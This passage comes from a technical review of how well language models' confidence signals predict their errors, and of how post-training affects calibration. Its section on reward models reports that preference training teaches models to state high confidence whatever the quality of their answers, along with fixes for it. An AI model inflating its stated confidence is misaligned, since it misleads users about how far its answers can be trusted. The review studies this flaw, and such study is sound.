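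Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, published in *Nature* in 2024, on six post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

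The classifier needed labelled training answers, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no labels, which is an advantage for anyone who cannot predict what users will ask. But P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

### Short and long answers

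The advantage of sampling depends on how much text the model writes. Vashurin and colleagues compared about 30 signals on two base models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, sequence probability was the best signal for one model and the second best for the other, while sampling methods did much worse. When the answer is one letter, repeated sampling only estimates a probability that can be read directly from the model. On TriviaQA and CoQA, sampling methods did best.

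The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (0 is random, 1 is ideal) by answer length. The method in the last row measures how similar in meaning the sampled answers are to one another, without sorting them into groups.

| Signal | 1–2 characters | 7–24 characters | 86–138 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
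| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Similarity among samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The type of task also changes with answer length in the table. The shortest answers are mostly exam letters, and the longer ones include worked arithmetic, translations and summaries. Still, token-based signals lose most of their value in long text, while the similarity measure loses very little.

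*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a much larger gap, even when the model gives only its answer. On one of the paper's three benchmarks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of about 0.60 for sequence probability, 0.59 for mean token entropy and 0.83 for the number of different meanings among its samples. It is unclear why sequence probability did so poorly there when it did well on short answers in the other comparison. The prompt may be part of the reason, given how far Kim and Kang moved token probabilities by changing it. ECE can also be misleading on its own. In the same test, mean token entropy had an ECE of 0.06 and the number of meanings had one of 0.28, so a ranking by ECE would have favoured mean token entropy, even though it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

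In very small models, token entropy may carry almost no information. Mudgal tested models with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, and it was near zero for right and wrong answers alike. These results call for caution because each combination had only 20 to 50 questions and Mudgal's token entropies did not match the sampled answers.

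### Long scientific answers

Many current systems write pages of reasoning before answering. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested whether uncertainty signals still work when models do this. They collected 685,000 responses from open models of up to 70 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the easiest set, which was arithmetic word problems, and 2,403 tokens on the hardest, GPQA, which contains expert science questions written so that people cannot simply look up the answers.

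For multiple-choice questions, the model judged separately whether each option was correct. Müller and colleagues ran this ten times per option and used the share of runs with the same verdict as the confidence in that verdict. If eight runs judge an option correct and two judge it incorrect, the confidence is 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect". For arithmetic, they used the share of runs that gave the same final number.

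Of the four signals, only agreement was well calibrated. In ordinary post-trained models, stated confidence clustered on a few high values and showed no relation to accuracy. It did somewhat better in models trained to reason at length, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was correct.

The fourth signal, claim-conditioned probability, scores each token based on its likely alternatives and is meant to count only those that would change the meaning. These scores are multiplied over the whole text, so a 1,000-token response would get a confidence of 0.00004 even if every token scored 0.99. The signal works better on short passages. When Vashurin and colleagues applied it to single claims in English biographies generated by a 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.74, the best of the six signals they tried.

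The result for agreement has some limits. One of Müller and colleagues' summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if confidence were always 20 points too high. Their reliability diagrams are better evidence, and they also show good calibration. The yes-or-no format may be a more serious limit, because only one option in four is correct and a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. The arithmetic questions have no options and gave similar results, but each answer is a single number, which makes agreement easy to recognise.

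Müller and colleagues also tested the probabilities of the answer letters when the model had to reply with a letter alone. These probabilities were less well calibrated on multi-step problems than on factual recall, and in most model families their calibration was worse after post-training.

### Stated confidence and difficulty

Tests of commercial models often have to rely on stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their main analyses and tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

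That average combines very different results on easy and hard questions. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, accuracy was 59% and the models were overconfident. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all of them were underconfident. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions. For example, someone who always reports 80% confidence will be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

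Logic problems differ from trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which only difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year margin, the models' estimates averaged 34%, while the true figure was 10%.

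Models that reason at length did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for ordinary chat models. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average, and its overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, so its stated confidence hardly changed with the question. Newer models have since replaced all 11 models tested, and the gap between reasoning and chat models is a reason not to apply the overall averages to current systems.

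The format of a question can change its difficulty and, as a result, the model's measured calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first without answer options and then with the correct answer among three wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. The higher accuracy could explain most of this fall, even if the model became no better at judging its own answers. If it was overconfident at every confidence level in the first test, an accuracy of 35% and an ECE of 0.45 imply an average confidence of about 80%. At 73% accuracy, the same average confidence would be only seven points too high.

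Calibration also differed by the kind of fact. Without answer options, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.35 for questions about places, 0.41 for dates, 0.51 for people and 0.53 for numbers. Chhikara suggests that training text covers geography well and that models confuse people with similar names. The smaller models had an ECE above 0.7 for all four kinds, so the kind of fact made little practical difference for them.

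### Knowledge and reasoning in an exam

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison across subjects in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions in 14 categories, most with ten options. The models replied with the number of an option, and the researchers computed the entropy of the one or two tokens in that reply. A separate model with 123 billion parameters labeled each question by whether it required complex reasoning and how many steps it would take.

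The table gives the AUROC of token entropy for a selection of subjects and for questions with few or many reasoning steps.

| Questions | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Economics | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Psychology | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Physics | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
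| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All questions | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors well on questions that depend on knowledge and poorly on those that depend on reasoning. Their main example is Phi-4, with 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. A likely explanation is that uncertainty about which fact is right spreads a model's probabilities across several answers, whereas a mistake in a calculation can concentrate them on one wrong answer.

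The figures support this only in part. AUROC varied less with whether a question needed complex reasoning than with its subject. It was 0.59 for Phi-4 on questions that did not need complex reasoning and 0.56 on those that did, compared with 0.79 and 0.76 for the largest Qwen model. For the largest model, AUROC was also lower in law and history than in mathematics, although most people would expect law and history to depend heavily on knowledge. History has only 381 questions, so its AUROC could be off by about 0.06 in either direction, but law has 1,101. The reasoning labels also came from another model, and the researchers say that human annotation could reveal more.

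The choice of model mattered more than whether a question required reasoning. Mistral's token entropy was close to useless overall, and worse than chance in physics, chemistry and engineering. The largest Qwen model scored at least 0.67 in every subject, but the smallest Qwen model was the best calibrated of the four, with accuracy rising steadily with confidence. The models had to choose an option without writing out any working, so the low scores in mathematics may not apply to systems that reason first. Agreement was well calibrated for long scientific answers, which suggests that the low scores do not extend to that signal.

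### Quiz questions with easier and easier clues

ECE figures are hard to judge without knowing how well people would do on the same questions. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 243 quiz questions. Each question gives a series of increasingly easy clues to one answer, and a team can interrupt at any point to answer. In the paper's example, a correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so a good team answers as soon as it is confident enough.

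Seventeen teams of experienced players competed against each other and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each model answered when its average token probability passed a threshold the researchers had set using older quiz questions. The models gave more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the human teams. GPT-4 was especially likely to answer early, when the clues contained little information.

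Weaker knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In a separate exercise, 15 players wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would have interrupted. The lower three quarters of these players were less accurate than the best models for most of each question. But when players had the right answer, they were usually more than 50% likely to interrupt, while the models stayed below 45%. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to commit to a correct guess, while the models became less likely to.

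Sung and colleagues also propose a measure called CalScore, which gives errors more weight when people do not yet know the answer. For each clue, they compute

(1 − h) × g × c

where c is the model's confidence, g is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and h is the share of human attempts up to that clue that were correct. A wrong guess with a confidence of 0.9 counts as −0.9 if h is zero but only −0.45 if h has reached one half. CalScore averages these values over the clues, rescales the average to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts it from 1, so lower is better. A perfect score requires being right early with full confidence, which means that the measure rewards knowledge as well as calibration. With stated confidence, GPT-4 had a slightly better CalScore than GPT-4o (0.588 against 0.604) but a worse ECE (0.259 against 0.224).

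The comparison is biased against the models. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked, and were instructed to revise each question until the model failed on all but the last clues. They were also encouraged to use clues that produced confident wrong guesses. No one selected clues to make people overconfident. The result therefore shows that skilled players can judge their own knowledge on questions where models of that generation could not, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary questions.

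Models did best when a clue contained a distinctive name, such as a protein or a neighbourhood, and worst when it described something without naming it or when several answers seemed plausible. When a question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 wrongly answered "Zora Neale Hurston". Human players did best in literature, which was the weakest or second-weakest subject for every model.

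### Errors that stay the same

Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are, so it misses wrong answers that the model gives every time, such as common misconceptions learned in training. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma3-1B had answer-level entropy near zero on all five sets of questions, yet it got 35% to 60% of the questions wrong.

In the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem affects most current methods. Clustering sorts data into groups without any information about what the groups should be. Semantic entropy does this directly, by grouping answers that have the same meaning. Similarity-based methods do it less directly, by estimating how many separate groups the answers form. In both cases, the result depends only on how the answers relate to each other, not on the facts.

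They extend the argument to P(True) because the model's internal activations form separate groups for high and low values. This is less convincing, since many useful scores would separate activations this way, including one that tracked the truth perfectly. They exclude token entropy, groups of independently trained models, and classifiers trained on labelled answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that the methods do not measure one common quantity. They applied three of them to a set of science questions, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and compared the questions that each method rated most uncertain. Of the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, about 24% were also in the top 10% for a similarity-based method, and about 15% were in the top 10% for P(True). Two random lists would share 10%. The overlap between the methods is very low if they are supposed to measure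 the same thing, but it does not show that any of them fails to predict errors, because each can catch different errors.

Farquhar and colleagues had already limited their claims in the *Nature* paper to arbitrary errors, or confabulations. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data or faulty reasoning, and that it cannot guarantee factual answers. They claim that arbitrary errors are a large share of all errors, and point out that semantic entropy did better than the classifier even though the classifier could in principle detect consistent errors too.

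That argument is indirect, because the classifier was a simple one and may just have been poor. The AUROC itself gives a firmer limit. An error that never varies has zero entropy, so compared with a correct answer it can at best tie, and a tie counts as half. If a share s of all errors is of this kind, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

With the average of 0.79, s, the share of errors with no variation among the ten answers, can be at most 42%. At least 58% of the errors in those tests therefore involved some variation. This calculation applies only to those models and questions.

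The number of errors that count as consistent also depends on the sampling settings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would be wrong about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 would be wrong about 40% of the time. Some errors that look like fixed beliefs at a low temperature would therefore look like uncertainty at a higher one.

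Chen and colleagues consider this sensitivity a flaw. As the temperature approaches zero, all samples become identical and the AUROC of any sampling method falls to 0.5. They want researchers to report results over a range of temperatures rather than only at the best one. The evidence on how much temperature matters is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues found that it had a significant effect and that a temperature of 0.5 worked best, while Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to sampling details.

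Chen and colleagues argue that people who deploy a model need a warning when it is wrong. On another view, uncertainty describes what a model believes, so a signal that shows high confidence in a false belief is working correctly. Chen and colleagues accept that such a signal is useful for studying models, but they note that the field already judges its methods by AUROC against correct answers, which only makes sense if uncertainty should indicate whether an answer is correct.

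Another defence is that agreement works well enough in practice, and the long-form science results support this. If consistent errors had been common there, answers with full agreement would have been wrong much more often than the confidence implied. Müller and colleagues list three conditions that can undermine agreement: repeated errors, ambiguous questions, and mistakes in deciding which answers match. They found no sign that any of these was systematic in their tests. Chen and colleagues argue against this defence in general, saying that a good average can hide the most dangerous cases. In medicine, for example, a confident error about a dose matters more than many uncertain errors that a user would have checked anyway.

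They mainly propose measuring how many errors a signal catches while wrongly flagging fewer than one in a thousand correct answers. A second test uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and adjusts its size so that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If a signal gives high confidence to wrong answers, the sets must be larger to reach 90%, so their size reveals the problem.

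Both tests need a definite standard of correctness. Chen and colleagues would first require every uncertainty method to succeed on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. For open-ended questions, they propose splitting each answer into individual claims and checking those against outside sources. They consider it unsound to evaluate the methods on creative or subjective text, because measures such as AUROC are undefined when people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error.

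## The same models before and after post-training

The tests so far mixed base models with assistants. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it shows how much of the assistant's overconfidence comes from post-training. The base model is usually better calibrated, but studies disagree about which stage of post-training makes calibration worse.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

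Base models are trained only to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. They are not trained to report how sure they are of an answer. The loss is lowest when token probabilities match the frequencies in the text. It is less obvious why a model's probabilities for whole answers, which can be worded in many ways, should also be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

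They group every text the model could write by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group, as in semantic entropy. The model's confidence is the total for the most probable group, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the answer key. It is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy.

Suppose the largest class has a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every text in that class by 0.64 on each of these questions, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one, would lower confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on whether the answer falls in the largest class would drop from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of sorting texts into classes, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment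 of this kind would lower its loss.

The next step assumes that a finished base model should have no easily learned improvements left, because developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Nobody has proved this for real language models, but earlier theoretical work proved a weaker result, that training a somewhat larger network removes any gain a small network could represent.

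Whether the adjustment is easy to learn is a separate question. Because the model writes one token at a time, it would have to change the probability of the very first token according to where the answer is likely to end up. Let p be a token's original probability and g the chance that the answer will land in the largest class after that token. The new probability is proportional to

p × (1 + (eʷ − 1) g)

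where w is the strength of the adjustment. In the example eʷ is 0.64. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies a token's probability by 0.64 if the token makes the largest class certain, by 1 if it rules that class out, and by 0.82 if it leaves an even chance. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could do this if it had access to g. That makes the adjustment easy to represent, but they have no proof that training would find it.

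The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can infer from the question alone which answers it is likely to give and how often, even if it cannot identify the correct one. This should be easy for a question about the capital of Australia and hard for a problem that takes a page of working.

The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because training text often repeats those misconceptions. A local custom that most writers describe wrongly would cause the same problem. Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model could be calibrated on trivia as a whole but overconfident about one country and underconfident about another. The theory extends to such a subset only if the model can recognise which questions belong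 to it and similar material makes up a reasonable share of the training text. Questions that name a country are easy to recognise, but the training text may contain too little about small communities.

### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Training on preferences or rewards can break this calibration, because it optimises something other than predicting text. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because the model cannot predict its answer before working through the steps.

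They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems). For each question, they showed the model five examples and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. The examples led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration error with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of using bins.

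Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error showed no relation to their accuracy. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Reasoning harmed calibration on both mathematics collections. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if half the samples give the correct answer, 72, and the others each give a different wrong answer, the confidence is only 0.5. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

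To test the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for five Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers to GSM8K problems. The predictions were poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration was poor in the same cases. This fits the theory, although the experiment covered only one model family and one set of questions. It does not require an answer key, so researchers could also run it on questions without one.

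Nakkiran and colleagues' results on reasoning are hard to reconcile with those of Müller and colleagues, who found agreement among long answers well calibrated in post-trained models, including on arithmetic word problems. The two studies used different models and prompts. Müller and colleagues also scored every answer that appeared among the samples, while Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common one. It is unclear which of these differences explains the conflict. Reasoning also doesn't harm every signal. Michael and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length stated better-calibrated confidence than chat models did.

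### Earlier evidence on preference training

Researchers knew about the contrast between base models and assistants before they had a theory to explain it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed all the answer options with letters, even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Showing the options may explain why these misconceptions harmed calibration less than the later theory would suggest.

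Calibration improved with model size in these tests, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for sampled answers. The multiple-choice format may explain the difference. To pick the right letter, a model must match each letter to its option, and small models may do this badly even when they could produce a calibrated range of answers in their own words.

Kadavath and colleagues ran what they call a quick experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from human preferences to score responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. At that temperature, an option with a probability of 0.97 against three others at 0.01 falls to 0.68. Temperature cannot change the order of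 the options, so the correction suggests that RLHF had mainly exaggerated existing differences between their probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no single temperature could fix.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) is also often cited as evidence that preference training worsens calibration on multiple-choice questions. These early studies compared models only before and after post-training, so they could not separate the effects of its stages.

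### Instruction tuning or preference training?

Post-training often begins with instruction tuning, which continues next-token training on example requests and responses. Preference training usually follows. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined the two stages separately in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They measured how well calibrated its next-token probabilities were on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and exam questions.

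Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data worsened it further. Training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, worsened calibration more than training on a collection of the same size written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's repetitive content. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca model had little further effect.

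Nakkiran and colleagues found almost the reverse in three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the instruction-tuned version were both fairly well calibrated. The version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, was much less well calibrated.

The design of the earlier study may explain part of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Their instruction-tuning experiments showed that LoRA limits damage to calibration, so their RLHF run may have done less damage than usual. The run also started from a model whose calibration had already been harmed by instruction tuning. The two studies used different preference methods and different uncertainty signals.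 One measured the probability of a single token, and the other measured the share of sampled answers with the same meaning.

The theory does not rule out instruction tuning as a cause of miscalibration either. Instruction tuning minimises the same loss as the original training, but on a much smaller and narrower collection of text. A model can become calibrated for that collection and lose calibration elsewhere.

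In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) show how much the data matter. They further trained a post-trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in three ways on identical data, which covered the same seven tasks as the test. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label for tasks with fixed options and a form of P(True) for the others.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
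| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration here, even though it is the same kind of training as instruction tuning. This is probably because the model was trained on the tested tasks, including judging its own answers. General instruction data do not include these tasks, so the repair may not carry over to other types of question.

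The figures from Xie and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reinforcement learning and DPO degrade confidence. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and neither method raised its ECE. DPO did reduce AUROC slightly, and they attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy rather than better confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained a larger Qwen model with rewards for correct mathematics. Average confidence rose during training, and the paper's measure of calibration error on a set of competition problems rose slightly, from 0.312 to 0.362.

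The post-training stage that matters most may differ between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) followed two OLMo-2 models through post-training and measured their branching factor, roughly the number of likely continuations at each step, while they wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut the branching factor by 42% and DPO cut it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they cut it by 15% and 26%. A model that knows more should narrow its answers, so a lower branching factor does not by itself mean poor calibration. But it can matter when several answers are valid, and post-training can also make a model less uncertain on questions that divide people.

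### Model weights and chat templates

Post-trained models usually get questions in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Most comparisons used the template only for the post-trained model, so either the training or the template could have caused the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by also testing post-trained models with the base model's plain prompt. The table gives ECE on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

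| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, ECE rose by 0.131 with post-training and by another 0.027 with the template, so the change in weights accounts for about five sixths of the increase. Accuracy improved by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively. These ECE figures include the probabilities of all four options rather than only the chosen one, so they are not directly comparable with figures from other studies. Post-trained models were also worse calibrated than their base models on P(True), stated percentages and verbal labels from "very low" to "very high".

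The template seems to matter more when the model writes its answer out. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 short factual questions. In every pair, the post-trained model made at least ten times as many confident errors (wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95) as the base model, and its ECE was much higher. Some of the paper's tables are inconsistent with one another, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

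*The Alignment Paradox* also attributes confident errors more to the weights than to the template, but its counts contradict this for two of the three model pairs. Removing the template eliminated about half of the confident errors in a Mistral model, three fifths in a Qwen model and more than four fifths in a Llama model. The comparison is imperfect because the base models saw two worked examples, while the post-trained models without a template saw none. A template effect this large would fit the results of Kim and Kang, who found that prompts strongly affect the token probabilities of written answers but make little difference when the model picks a letter.

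*The Alignment Paradox* reports that repeated sampling often does not reveal the uncertainty of post-trained models, though it might if post-training only sharpened token probabilities. In ten samples at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the confident errors in post-trained models stayed the same, and the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.51, compared with 0.78 for base models. Farquhar and colleagues, however, obtained an average of 0.79 with post-trained models. Much of this gap is probably due to the selection of errors, because *The Alignment Paradox* describes the repeated sampling only for errors with very high token probability, and such answers will rarely vary from run to run. The low AUROC should therefore not be taken as a general figure for assistants.

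### Reward models that favour confidence

Preference training may also teach models to state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a standard test of reward models and added random confidence scores to them. The reward models consistently favoured a response with a score of 7 to 10 over the same response with a score of 0 to 3, even when it was one of the rejected responses.

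Training on such rewards can teach a model to state high confidence whatever the quality of its answer. Leng and colleagues compared two preference-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions on common-sense questions. The instruction-tuned versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained models mostly gave the highest ones.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Leng and colleagues corrected it in two ways. One was to retrain the reward model so that it favoured high scores on preferred responses and low scores on rejected ones. The other left the reward model alone and changed the reward during training to

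r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a response one point better than average gains 0.8 and a response one point worse loses 0.8.

Both corrections gave lower ECE than ordinary preference training, with similar accuracy, in Llama and Mistral models on six sets of questions. On GSM8K, the retrained reward model lowered the Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points. Adding requests for confidence to the training prompts without correcting the reward worked less well. These results are good evidence that the reward contributes to overconfident statements, but weaker evidence about token probabilities, because the responses in ordinary preference data rarely include confidence scores.

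### Answers presented as the model's own

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer attributed to it.

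Confidence was higher in all six models for answers presented as the model's own. The average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for verbal labels. Differences ranged from about 0.02 for the larger Llama model's percentages to 0.46 for the larger Qwen model's labels. Chat templates give models an explicit way to distinguish their own text from text that someone else supplied. Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out that language models usually lack one.

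Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 for P(True) and 0.26 for verbal labels. However, any change that lowered confidence in every option would have produced some of this reduction, because the models were overconfident and three quarters of the options were wrong.

### Languages that tuning left out

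Instruction data are mostly in English and a few other widely written languages, but tuning on them also affects a model's confidence in other languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on such data and tested them on translated exam questions, including GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages. The table gives averages over these languages for models tuned on OpenHermes, one of the instruction datasets.

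| Model | Base: accuracy, ECE | Tuned: accuracy, ECE | Tuned with label smoothing: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 0.051 | 37.2%, 0.317 | 37.0%, 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 0.041 | 37.2%, 0.053 | 37.4%, 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 0.023 | 43.9%, 0.071 | 43.8%, 0.032 |

The clearest case is Yoruba, a West African language that was absent from the tuning data. After tuning, confidence on the Yoruba questions rose but accuracy stayed the same. A developer who checked only the English results would miss this.

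Instruction tuning can raise confidence without improving answers, but it does not always do so. On a harder test in 29 languages, tuning on OpenHermes lowered the Mistral model's ECE from 0.150 to 0.132. The Gemma model's accuracy on that test rose from 13.7% to 25.3%, although its ECE also rose, from 0.040 to 0.171.

Label smoothing (last column of the table) changes the training target. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the token that came next. Smoothing at a rate of 0.1 takes a tenth of that probability and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, which discourages extreme confidence. Label smoothing reduced ECE for every model and tuning collection on both tests, with little or no loss of accuracy, and needed no additional data in the neglected languages.

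These tests use the same questions in every language. The Yoruba version, for example, contains translated exam questions on subjects such as law and physics rather than questions about life in a Yoruba town, so the results do not show how tuning affects confidence in local knowledge.

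## Proofs and controlled tests on questions with several valid answers

The translated exam questions, like nearly all the tests so far, each had one right answer. On such questions, disagreement among a model's answers usually points to missing knowledge. But when asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, a model that knows the film well may say Elsa on one run and Anna on the next. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no score computed only from a model's answer probabilities can always distinguish this harmless variety from missing knowledge. Experiments mostly support this, although the size of the problem depends on the model and on how the question is asked.

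### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Tomov and colleagues describe the truth as a set of probabilities. If only one answer is right, it has a true probability of 1. If several are valid, they share the probability. Let tᵢ be the true probability of answer i and pᵢ the probability the model gives it, after grouping answers by meaning as in semantic entropy. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

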